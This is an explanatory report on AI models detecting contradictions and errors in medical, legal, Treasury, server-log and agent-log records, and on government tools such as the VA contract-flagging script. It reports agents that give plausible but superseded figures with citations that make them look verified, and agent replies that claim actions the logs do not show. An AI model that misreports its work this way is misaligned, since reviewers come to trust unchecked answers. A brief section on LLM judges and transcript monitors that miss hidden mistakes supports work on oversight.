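Three lawyers from a Brazilian firm tried the system and found the side-by-side comparison useful. One noticed that it sometimes presented a rule and its exception as a contradiction. One agreed that they would use it in their own work, one was neutral and one preferred a tool the firm already had. Sante and colleagues didn't measure whether lawyers find more contradictions with the system than without it.

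### Cancer records and the best results so far

A study of cancer records provides the strongest evidence that models can do this work well. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes the study, in which Peter May and colleagues inserted errors such as wrong chemotherapy regimens and conflicting laboratory values into artificial records. In complex discharge summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors and o4-mini found 87.8%. Cancer specialists found 47.8% on average, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model, found 35.6%.

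All four rates correspond to whole numbers out of 90 (88, 79, 43 and 32), so this part of the test may have included only about 90 errors. Even with so few, the gap between Gemini and the specialists is too large to be due to chance. But Gemini might not do as well on a whole chart. A discharge summary describes one hospital stay, and a model may detect a wrong regimen because it differs from the usual treatment, even without a second statement to compare it with.

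Targeted Oncology doesn't report the length of the summaries or how often the models flagged correct text, although it mentions false positives as a concern. The false-alarm rate matters a lot when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain an error. A system that finds all 20 but also flags 5% of the other summaries raises 49 false alarms, so most of its flags are wrong. *Train-Time and Test-Time Computation in Large Language Models for Error Detection*, a 2025 study of five kinds of medical error, found precisions of only 62% for GPT-4 and 55% for o1. These models are older, and the errors included wrong diagnoses and wrongly identified infections, which take medical judgement to detect more than comparison of statements.

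Models have also found errors that nobody planted. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), a combination of Gemini and GPT found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document. It also flagged substantive problems that human reviewers had missed in recently published cancer guidelines, including impossible scoring formulas and wrong definitions of tumour stages. But the models did this only when told to act as auditors. When asked to update a guideline, they tended to copy existing errors, such as an invalid trial number, without comment.

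There is good evidence that strong models can find explicit conflicts in a single short document, such as two different values for the same laboratory test. The evidence is weaker for conflicts between distant clauses and for those that depend on an exception or on outside law. Searching for similar clauses and rereading them in context helps considerably, but most of the evidence for this comes from planted contradictions. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicts in regulations in which 87% of the cases were artificial. A planted contradiction usually directly reverses one sentence, whereas real ones often arise when someone updates one policy and forgets another.

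### Witnesses who disagree

Tests on real case files with conflicting witness statements are scarce. The closest, *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), draws on real pollution cases with inspection records, monitoring reports and interview transcripts. The models handled tasks with clear rules well but were unreliable at detecting contradictions and combining several sources, and larger models did not reliably do better. The researchers built the tasks from standardised case summaries, so the results don't show how well a model would handle a complete file.

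A system should also handle conflicting testimony differently from conflicting clauses. If two witnesses give different times for the same meeting, the file correctly records a disagreement and contains no drafting error. The system should report both times and who gave them. Sami and colleagues cite research in which models confidently chose one side of a conflict without mentioning that the sources disagreed. In a case summary, that would hide a dispute the court has to settle.

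## Treasury accounts whose figures were later revised

A finance ministry may publish a provisional figure in September and a corrected one in December, and both documents stay in the archive. An AI system that reads the accounts has to detect that the September figure has been superseded and use the December one.

Databricks, a company that sells software for storing and analysing business data, has built two tests on such archives. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which has 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletins, published monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. The collection has 89,000 pages and over 26 million numbers, and issues from before 1996 are scans of printed paper. The second test followed later in 2026 and, according to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, has 90 questions about the federal government's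 accounts of receipts and expenditures from 1793 to 2024, which fill about 120,000 pages. Both tests are scored strictly, so 543.1 million counts as wrong if the correct answer is 543 million.

### Why one quantity has several values

The Treasury often publishes an estimate first and revises it when more information arrives. For example, the September 2013 Bulletin gives American liabilities to foreigners for March, May and June of that year, and the December issue revises the values for all three months. A printed issue can't be updated, so the September figures can at most be labeled provisional.

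Units, names and reporting periods change too. A customs table from March 1941 is in thousands of dollars, and a table of bondholders from March 1980 is in millions. The accounts had moved from calendar to fiscal years by the middle of the 19th century. The 1793 volume lists individual payments, including four to Chief Justice John Jay, whereas modern volumes give totals for whole agencies. The 1793 volume also uses "do." (ditto) in place of repeated words.

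The latest document is not always the right source, because it may report a different quantity or cover a different period. Some quantities are also easy to confuse. Even when Databricks gave people the right pages, they sometimes took the total of public debt securities when the question asked for the total interest-bearing public debt. A system that simply favored newer tables would make similar mistakes whenever a newer table used a different definition.

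### Medicare spending from 1990 to 1994

One question in the second test asks how fast spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, grew between fiscal years 1990 and 1994. The system has to fit a straight line to the five annual figures and report its slope, the average increase per year. Each annual statement also has a column for the previous year, and Databricks requires the revised figure from that column instead of the one first reported. The figures in this table are invented and are given in millions of dollars.

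| Fiscal year | First report | Revised figure | Statement with the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100,000 | 99,400 | 1991 |
| 1991 | 108,000 | 108,500 | 1992 |
| 1992 | 119,000 | 119,700 | 1993 |
| 1993 | 131,000 | 130,900 | 1994 |
| 1994 | 144,000 | 144,900 | 1995 |

The standard method picks the line with the smallest sum of squared distances from the figures. For five consecutive years, its slope is

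slope = (−2 × 1990 figure − 1991 figure + 1993 figure + 2 × 1994 figure) / 10

The revised figures give an answer of 11,340, and the first reports give 11,100, which is 2.1% too low. No revision changes a figure by more than 0.7%. The error in the answer is larger because the slope depends on the differences between years, which are much smaller than the figures themselves.

The formula omits the 1992 figure because the middle year has no effect on the slope, so an agent that used the wrong version for 1992 alone would still get full marks. Databricks' explanation of the question refers to the statements for 1990 to 1994, but the 1994 statement contains only the first reported figure for 1994. Using that figure with the revised figures for the other four years gives a third answer, 11,160. Even a careful reader therefore needs to know how many years ahead to look for revisions.

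To arrive at 11,100, an agent searches for Medicare spending in 1990, opens the 1990 statement and finds a number in the right row. It does the same for the other years and uses a short program, which calculates the slope correctly. The agent reports that spending grew by $11,100.00 million a year and cites five official tables.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that agents working with the Bulletins often settled on the first plausible figure, despite instructions to use the most recent revision and not to rely on the first match. Attempts to enforce the check for later revisions often made things worse. The agents searched repeatedly until their context windows filled up, lost track of results they had already confirmed, and resorted to approximations when they ran out of steps.

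A reviewer can easily miss the mistake. Every number in the answer appears on the page the agent cites, so an LLM judge that checks claims against their sources would accept them all. The size of the result is also plausible. To find the error, the reviewer has to open a later volume that the answer doesn't mention. Repeating the run may not help, because several runs can stop at the same first report and agree with each other.

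### Parsing, search, version and calculation

An agent can fail on these questions by misreading the page, failing to find the right table, using a superseded figure, or calculating wrongly. In March 2026, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues varied the input to separate some of these causes. They gave agents either the whole collection or only the pages needed for the answer, and supplied the pages either as original PDF files or as text and tables that Databricks' own software had extracted, or parsed, from them.

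| Input | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, PDFs | 48.1% | 36.1% | 18.1% | 34.1% |
| Whole collection, parsed | 54.1% | 56.4% | 29.3% | 46.6% |
| Needed pages, PDFs | 60.9% | 54.9% | 39.1% | 51.6% |
| Needed pages, parsed | 66.9% | 65.4% | 46.6% | 59.7% |

Parsing the whole collection in advance raised the average score by 12.5 points and cut the average time per question from 23.6 to 3.9 minutes. The 16.1% relative gain in the paper's abstract matches the tests that used only the needed pages. In the tests that used the whole collection, the three relative gains average 44%.

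Old scans are the main difficulty. When models received the needed pages directly, GPT-5.4 did about 15% worse on documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on later ones, and the other two models did about 5% worse. Parsing software also makes mistakes. In one example, it got two numbers wrong in a table of monthly spending from the February 1950 Bulletin, and an agent that sees only the extracted table can't easily tell which two. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues attribute a 40% to 50% failure rate to parsing errors when agents read the PDFs. Better parsing raised the average by much less, so probably many of those questions had a second obstacle, or the better parser also misread the pages they relied on.

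**Search errors and version errors** are harder to separate. When the text was already parsed, giving the agents only the needed pages added 13 points. People had selected those pages, so the agents no longer had to find the table or work out which volume had the latest figure. The 13 points cover both kinds of error, and the paper doesn't report how many answers used a superseded figure.

Search results can leave out the information an agent needs to choose between versions of a figure. In another experiment, agents were 27% less accurate, in relative terms, when they retrieved pieces of the parsed documents by similarity of meaning than when they searched the files for words, partly because pieces from the middle of a table had lost their headings. Adding the document's name and date, the page header and the table's title to each piece raised accuracy by 21%. Without the date, an agent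 that receives two values for March 2013 can't tell which one came later.

The agents got about 40% of the questions wrong even when they had the needed pages in parsed form. Most of these were calculation errors, caused by rounding too early or using the wrong formula, such as sample variance instead of population variance. Others came from reading the wrong cell. Some of the rounding errors would hardly matter in practice, but the strict scoring marks them wrong, just as it does a figure that is off by half.

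Three annotators who had helped write the benchmark were slower and less accurate than the agents on 30 random questions from a larger set that included easier ones. Working from the full collection of PDFs, with the same instruction to use the latest revised values, the annotators got 34.6% right in an average of 31 minutes per question. The three agents averaged 50.0% in 15 minutes. The annotators made more mistakes with units and typing, while the agents had more trouble reading the pages.

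### Newer models on the Bulletins

Scores have risen quickly since March 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 was the first model to exceed 50%. That score must be for work with the original files, since GPT-5.4 had already reached 56.4% with parsed text. In the same announcement, Arnav Singhvi of Databricks says that the largest gains came from reading old and scanned pages, and that a single misread digit can send an agent in the wrong direction.

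OpenAI also reports 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4, which doesn't fit the other numbers. GPT-5.4 got 63.9% of the questions wrong in the March test, so 46% fewer errors would mean a score of about 65%. 46% more correct answers would mean a score of about 53%, so OpenAI may have confused the two measures in its announcement.

*Kimi K3*, the page for a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, lists a score of 63.3%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported the highest score here in September, 69.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, along with 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5 and 66.9% for Claude Opus 5.

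Anthropic gave its models extracted text, so these scores are not comparable with the 34.1% from March. The closest comparison is the 46.6% average for agents given parsed text, although the agent software differed. Anthropic warns that the set-up has a large effect and cites Databricks' result of 57.9% for Claude Fable 5, which had to read the pages as images. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so the set-up probably accounts for most of the 9-point gap between their scores. The progress is still substantial, but none of these announcements states how many of the remaining errors involve superseded figures, so the higher scores could come mostly from better reading and calculation.

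### Whether the gains carry over to a new collection

A rising score can mean that systems have become better at working with financial records in general, or that developers have adapted them to the Treasury Bulletins. The second collection is meant to distinguish these explanations. Databricks first used it in a competition where 11 academic teams built agents and then ran them on documents and questions they had not seen.

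Databricks also tested four leading models with their makers' standard agent software: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models averaged 37.5%, while the competition teams averaged 41.1% and the best team reached 63.3%. The four models' average rose to 52.8% when Databricks ran them inside Genie, its own agent for questions about company data.

In its announcement, Databricks puts more emphasis on a larger gain, from 26.0% to 50.0%, which it describes as a 92% improvement. This comparison covers a different set of five models, including the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, which scored only 15.6% with the standard software. For the four leading models, the gain was 15.3 points, or 41%. Genie also works from documents that Databricks' software has already parsed, while the standard agents had to process the files themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the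 gain comes from the agent's design. In the March tests, parsing alone added 12.5 points.

Databricks built both benchmarks and sells Genie and the parser, so it has an interest in these results. In the March paper, its parser averaged 50.4%, compared with 38.4% and 31.1% for two competing products. There is some evidence that the advantage is real. The first benchmark left out questions that two earlier agents had both answered correctly using Databricks' parsed text, which probably made the test harder for its own parser. The winning academic team answered 57 of the 90 questions correctly, compared with 54 for the best version of Genie, so a purpose-built agent can help even if Databricks didn't build it. But the average team did only slightly better than the standard agents.

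It is unclear whether the lower scores mean that the earlier progress was specific to the Bulletins. In a rough comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% on the first collection from page images and, judging by the gain that Databricks reports for Genie, about 45% on the second with standard software. With so few questions, the 13-point gap could be partly due to chance. The second test is also harder because its questions draw on an average of 6.7 documents, compared with about two in the first, and a system can misread a number or miss a revision in each one.

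If an agent has a 95% chance of getting the right value from any one document, and the errors are independent, it gets everything right from two documents 90% of the time and from seven only 70%. So a drop of this size could occur even if an agent's skill carried over completely. A better test would run an older and a newer model with the same software on both collections and compare the improvements. Databricks' published results for the second collection don't include GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger models from the March test, so they can't show how much of the progress since then carries over.

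Both collections also consist of American federal accounts. A system that does well on both might still struggle with a company's ledgers, where a correction may be in an email or a separate spreadsheet instead of next year's statement. Databricks reports that agents make the same kinds of mistakes on the second collection as on the first, including misreading pages and failing to reconcile figures across years.

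## Logs of server failures and of failed AI agents

The agents that read the Treasury accounts often settled on the first plausible figure. An agent reading records of server failures can easily make a similar mistake and blame the first anomaly it finds, because one fault usually sets off others. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on language models and software logs, the time-stamped messages that programs write while they run. These logs are hard to read because many services write at the same time, updates keep changing the format, and the messages that would explain a failure are often rare and buried among routine ones.

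### The OpenRCA task

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a root cause analysis (RCA) benchmark of 335 failures in three business systems, called Bank, Telecom and Market. For each failure, an AI system receives the data from a 30-minute window: log messages, measurements such as processor load, and traces, which record the path of each request through the software. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) report in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* that one window holds about 2 GB, far more than a model can take in at once.

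The system has to name the failed component, the reason for the failure, the time it began, or some combination of these. Components and reasons come from fixed lists, and the time must be right to within 60 seconds. A case counts as solved only if every requested item is correct.

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Telecom case in which the task was to explain a failure between 04:00 and 04:30. Two databases had brief spikes in connections between about 04:01 and 04:03, and an agent that stopped at this first anomaly would have blamed a database. But the service that users received changed only at 04:19, so the spikes came too early to explain the failure. From 04:19, one container (an isolated unit of running software) had unusually high processor use, and its requests were 3.9 times slower. The machine underneath was also busy, but a second container on it was healthy,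 and a fault in the machine would have affected both. The right answer was a processor fault in the first container.

When OpenRCA appeared in January 2025, the best system solved 11.3% of the cases. It combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Microsoft's reference agent, which writes and runs short programs to analyse the data.

### Settling on the first anomaly

Gopal and Krishnan ran the reference agent with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. In the runs they observed, it often left files unexamined and tended to pick the first anomaly it found. Kim, Park and colleagues had already counted such mistakes in 1,675 runs of the same agent with five models from 2025 (*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, 2026). To identify the mistakes, they had Claude Opus 4.5 answer yes-or-no questions about each run and then checked its answers. A single run could contain several mistakes.

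| Model | Cases solved | Skipped relevant data | Took a symptom for the cause | Misread the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 68.4% | 40.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.4% | 57.0% | 45.4% | 69.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.9% | 66.9% | 45.1% | 67.5% |
| Solar Pro 2 | 5.7% | 53.7% | 34.9% | 72.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | 73.5% | 34.2% | 79.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three times as many cases as Claude Sonnet 4, yet it mistook a symptom for the cause more often. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent's design is the main problem, because these mistakes are common with every model. But they tested only one design, so weaknesses shared by the models could also explain the mistakes. The counts don't show how much each mistake matters, but *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) offers some evidence. In its tests of models on similar tasks, sticking to an early idea and choosing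 evidence arbitrarily both strongly predicted a wrong diagnosis.

Kim and colleagues tested two new prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 Bank cases, but neither solved the problem. The first required a hypothesis for every type of measurement. The agent examined more of the data but still misread what it found. The second described common mistakes, including accepting the first anomaly as the cause. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same errors.

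Longer investigations do not always produce better diagnoses. In a test of incident diagnosis by Artificial Analysis (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns on average and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored about 46%. The test penalises models for naming other components in addition to the true cause. An agent can also keep investigating without changing its approach. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that confirmed the connections between services were normal but did not then check the gateway or the configuration. In other runs, the agent named the right cause without collecting the evidence for it. Scoring only the final answer would give those runs full marks.

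### Missing knowledge or poor procedure

An agent may choose the wrong anomaly because it reasons badly about the evidence, or because it doesn't know which patterns point to which fault. Changing the reference agent's instructions can't show which explanation is right, because the agent gathers evidence as it reasons, so any change also affects which evidence it collects.

Gopal and Krishnan therefore fixed the evidence in advance. A program used that day's values to set thresholds for each measurement, then extracted the readings in the window that crossed them. Every version of their own agent received the same extract and the same tools for searching logs and traces, so differences in score had to come from the instructions or from chance. The extract was rarely the problem. In 69 of 70 cases from one Market installation, it contained anomalies for the component that had failed, and in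 65 some of these were at about the right time.

The researchers varied two parts of the instructions. One was a five-step procedure: list the anomalies, group them, analyse each group, select the cause and review the choice. The other was a set of rules for telling faults apart. An invented example is "If free memory falls steadily before requests slow down, suspect a memory leak."

To produce the rules, Gopal and Krishnan gave a model the correct answers for the 70 cases. For each case, the model reconstructed a chain of evidence leading to the answer and compared it with the agent's reasoning. Further steps turned these comparisons into general rules and discarded any rule that did not cite a specific piece of evidence. They then tested the rules on 78 cases from a second Market installation, which has the same types of fault but different individual components.

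| Procedure | Rules | Cases solved (of 78) | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 11 | 14.10% |
| Yes | Written from fault names and a list of measurements | 15 | 19.23% |
| Yes | Written by hand with an AI assistant | 19 | 24.36% |
| Yes | Mined | 28 | 35.90% |
| No | None | 22 | 28.21% |
| No | Mined | 33 | 42.31% |

The mined rules probably helped because they describe signals that occur in this system. The rules written from fault names were based on a model's general ideas about servers. In 53 of 180 places, they relied on a measurement that never crossed its threshold, compared with 1 of 168 for the mined rules. The rise from 14.10% to 35.90% remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the mined rules' lead over the other two sets did not.

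The procedure seems to have done harm, since the agent solved 22 cases without it and 11 with it, although this difference was not significant after correction. Most of the harm apparently came from one instruction, to prefer the candidate whose anomaly began earliest. Deleting only that instruction raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 19 and cut the typical error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34. The instruction relies on causes coming before their effects. Gopal and Krishnan suspect, but have not tested, that the first readings in a window are often left over from an earlier fault, in which case the agent was diagnosing the wrong failure.

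The experiment doesn't completely separate the effects of knowledge and procedure. Of the 158 mined rules, 37 concern start times or the choice between candidates, and seven of these contradict the instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly. Some of the gain from the rules may come from correcting the procedure. Still, the evidence points more to missing knowledge than to a poor procedure. Gopal and Krishnan also cite RCAFlow, a system whose published results work out to 38.8% of all 335 cases solved with a file of diagnostic rules and 11.9% without it. Microsoft's reference agent has the same file and does much worse, so rules are not enough if the agent gathers and uses evidence badly.

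### Better evidence and newer models

Wang and colleagues also extract the evidence before passing it to the model. Their programs turn each window into short cards, each describing one anomaly. The model can look up details but can't read the raw data or write code. The table compares their system, EviRCA, with the reference agent on the full benchmark. The figure for GPT-5.2 is calculated from Gopal and Krishnan's results for the separate systems.

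| Published | Agent | Model | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Reference agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% |
| February 2026 | Reference agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% |
| July 2026 | Reference agent | GPT-5.2 | 22.1% |
| September 2026 | Reference agent | Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.4% |
| September 2026 | Reference agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.1% |
| September 2026 | EviRCA | Qwen3.7-Plus | 40.6% |
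| September 2026 | EviRCA | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% |

The new design roughly tripled the score with the same model, which supports Kim and colleagues' view that design matters. It also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens. The choice of model matters too, since with the old design GPT-5.2 did clearly better than the other models, and LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of EviRCA's remaining errors are in judgement. In 22.5% of the failed cases with a single fault, the component responsible was missing from the cards. In 35%, the model chose a component that had a stronger anomaly but was only affected by the fault. This is the same kind of failure as finding the negative allergy test in a chart and giving it too little weight.

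The newest models do much better on some other tests. On *RCA Bench*, from Edge Delta, a company that sells monitoring software, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have perfect scores, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 0.972 out of 1. Models did worse on Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench*, where the top pass rate was 65% in October 2026. Models must trace the whole chain of failures in that test, and the service that raises the alarm is usually the last one affected. The two tests use different cases, so the gap doesn't prove that tracing a chain is harder than naming its start, but it is a reason to test both. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that older datasets label the cause but not the path from it to the symptom, so a model can succeed by matching patterns.

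### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Companies also keep logs of their AI agents' model outputs, searches and tool results. When a task fails, someone has to find the mistake in the log. Suppose an agent has to report a company's sales for 2024. At step 3 it opens the file for 2023, at step 6 it adds up the figures correctly, and at step 9 it reports the wrong total. The error is visible at step 9, but the agent made it at step 3, and the later steps were reasonable given the wrong file.

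Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model can find that third step. It contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive step. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right result. An algorithm assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and these logs have at most ten steps. People designed the agents in the other 58, which are harder to diagnose. TRAIL, also from 2025, has 148 complete logs with human labels, according to *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). TRAIL tests whether a model can find the errors in a log, rather than one decisive step.

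Current models identify the decisive step at most about half the time. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 identified it in 45.2% of the 126 short runs, and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45.2% to 50.0% of them across repeated tests. Random guessing scores 11.9%. In the main test, the researchers cut each step off at 1,500 characters, which may explain some of the misses.

Rafi and colleagues' system first works out how the agents should have solved the task, then traces which steps depend on which others. It scored 46.0% on the short runs with MiniMax 2.5 and 29.1% on the harder runs with DeepSeek V3.2. The best model that received the harder logs in a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 18.9%, though it is an older model. An approximate answer can save an engineer time, and with MiniMax 2.5 the system came within five steps of the correct step in 53.4% of the harder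 runs.

Systems can score much higher when testers plant the mistakes. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and word fragments in them. It found the exact step in 90.9% of runs with a planted mistake but in only 27.1% of runs that had failed naturally. Part of the gap is probably because the natural failures come from another benchmark, with about 27 steps per run compared with six in the planted set, and the program had far fewer of them to learn from. Planted mistakes may also have a recognisable wording, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a system can diagnose real failures.

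### Judges that see only the reply

Some organisations read an agent's log only if an LLM judge finds a problem in the agent's final reply. They miss mistakes that don't show in the reply, such as issuing a correct refund without checking whether the customer was entitled to it.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this with an artificial customer-support desk. A script handled 100 requests correctly, and a program created 300 faulty runs, each with one planted mistake. Four of the six types of mistake left the reply identical to the one in the matching correct run. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from 2024.

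Given only the request and the reply, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these hidden mistakes, depending on the type of mistake. Its input was identical for each run and its clean twin, so it could not have detected the mistakes, and it flagged the clean twins just as often. Mohammadi's paired discrimination, the difference between the two flag rates, was therefore 0.

The apparent detection rates depended on the type of request. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the order was too old, not refundable or someone else's. Mistakes that the program planted only in refunds therefore looked easier to detect. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the rates fell to between 20% and 26%, although the judge's input was the same. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was told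 to check every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its 99% detection rate would be misleading without the results for clean runs.

When Qwen2.5 14B was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden mistakes and none of the 100 clean runs. The instruction mattered as well as the extra information. When the model saw every step but was asked only about the reply, paired discrimination was 0.69 instead of 1.

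The step-by-step judge still missed most invented promises in the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four false sentences to each of 50 correct replies. The judge caught an apology with a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run it approved a reply in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the log. The judges of clinical notes were much better at catching added content, but they were stronger models and were asked to compare the note with its source.

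It is unclear how well the step-by-step method works on natural failures. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found 13 runs in which the agent failed by stopping too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 runs and 18 of the other 47, while the step-by-step judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. An early stop usually shows in the reply, so seeing the steps could add little for these failures. Some of the 47 runs may also have contained invented promises, which the checker can't detect.

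Reading every step also makes the input longer. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) reported that models checking agents' transcripts missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts.

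## Two government tools: veterans' contracts and asylum interviews

In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a language model to pick out contracts it could cancel, but the model worked from only a small part of each contract. The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, now uses a model to summarise interviews with applicants. The danger there is that an official reads the summary instead of the interview.

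### A script that read the first pages

In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA, which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, began working there on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. By the next day, he had a first version of a script to flag contracts. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, and published its analysis in June 2025.

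The script sent each contract to a language model twice. In the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. The main test was whether the contract directly supported patient care. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of the document, so the second could not recover anything the cutoff had excluded from the first.

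ProPublica estimates that 10,000 characters is about 2,500 words, so the model would have received only 10% of a 25,000-word contract. That estimate is probably too high. English text has roughly six characters per word, counting spaces, which gives about 1,700 words, or 7% of the contract.

Experts consulted by ProPublica said the first pages of a contract contain little more than summary information. Consistent with this, the model flagged very few contracts for connections with diversity programmes, although the script included instructions to do so. Procurement experts said such details rarely appear so early in a contract.

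One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The model marked every field in its summary as "not found" and still labeled the contract munchable. It reasoned that it had no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and assumed that the services were administrative. The contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices. Ruling out a link to patient care requires reviewing the full record, but the model had only a few pages. The script needed a third outcome for contracts that the model could not assess from the text it had.

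The first pass also got many values wrong. It listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The repeated figure probably came from something the documents shared, such as a number on a standard form, and a simple count of repeated values would have revealed the error. In some cases, the model had received an outdated version of the contract and reported a misleadingly large amount. The correct values could have been looked up in USASpending, a public database, without a language model.

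Reading whole contracts would not have prevented all of the mistakes. The model flagged contracts for the department's internet service even though its explanation correctly identified what they were for. The explanation said that internet access is several steps removed from patient care and that staff could probably provide it themselves. The instructions did not explain which support services a hospital needs to treat patients. They did list tasks that staff could supposedly take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts on that ground. ProPublica also found that the clarifications added after earlier errors all concerned contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly.

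Lavingia acknowledged the flaws and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He told ProPublica he would never recommend acting on the script's output alone, and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. He also said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the department already had a contract for it. The older model only partly excuses the truncation, because the script could have split a 25,000-word contract into 10 to 15 pieces of 10,000 characters, although that would have cost more.

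### From flags to cancellations

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia says he gave VA staff a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that the department ended none of them without human review. Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, said contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said the cancellations would not harm veterans' care.

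ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The total may be higher, because the department had not disclosed exactly what it had cancelled. The flags may not have caused these cancellations, since officials could have chosen the same contracts for other reasons. The department was already cancelling contracts before the script existed. Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* covers an announcement from early March 2025, two weeks before Lavingia started.

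To learn more, an investigator would have to compare the flagged contracts with a reliable list of cancelled ones. The published counts show that such a list was hard to get.

| Date | Who counted | Count |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The department | 585 contracts cancelled |
| June 2025 | Democratic members of the Senate committee | 655 contracts cancelled |
| July 2025 | The department, in a list for Congress | 1,667 contracts terminated or about to be |
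| September 2026 | The department's Inspector General | 435 contracts terminated, out of 2,210 contract actions reviewed |

The counts cover different periods, and a single contract can include several actions, such as separate orders. But the July list was wrong. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), the Inspector General found that the department had terminated only 366 of the 1,667 contracts and later reinstated 17 of those. Most of the others were supply orders that had ended normally, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps.

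The department also overstated the value of the terminated contracts, first reporting $120.9 billion when they were worth about $1.1 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). One contract action listed at more than $21 billion was worth $74 million. These errors resemble the script's, but the Inspector General traced them to a faulty tracking dashboard and to officials who did not know contracting terminology.

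The inquiry also casts some doubt on the assurance that staff reviewed everything carefully. On 21 February 2025, officials received 1,049 contract actions to review in less than 11 hours, or about 95 an hour across the department. Some offices did not finish, and one official told the Inspector General that DOGE representatives and senior advisers ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. An email that ProPublica obtained limited staff to 255 characters to justify keeping a contract. Both the review and the email came before Lavingia wrote the script, so they do not show how carefully staff checked its flags a few weeks later.

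The contracting officers generally followed the rules for ending contracts, as Heckman (2026) also reports in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*. However, a department can follow these rules and still end a useful contract. It is unclear how many of the 435 terminated contracts the script had flagged.

### The asylum pilot

Transcripts of asylum interviews can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense a transcript into a short document for the official who decides the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two offices between May and October 2024. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

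According to the officials' own records, they reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average with a summary, a saving of 32%. That implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

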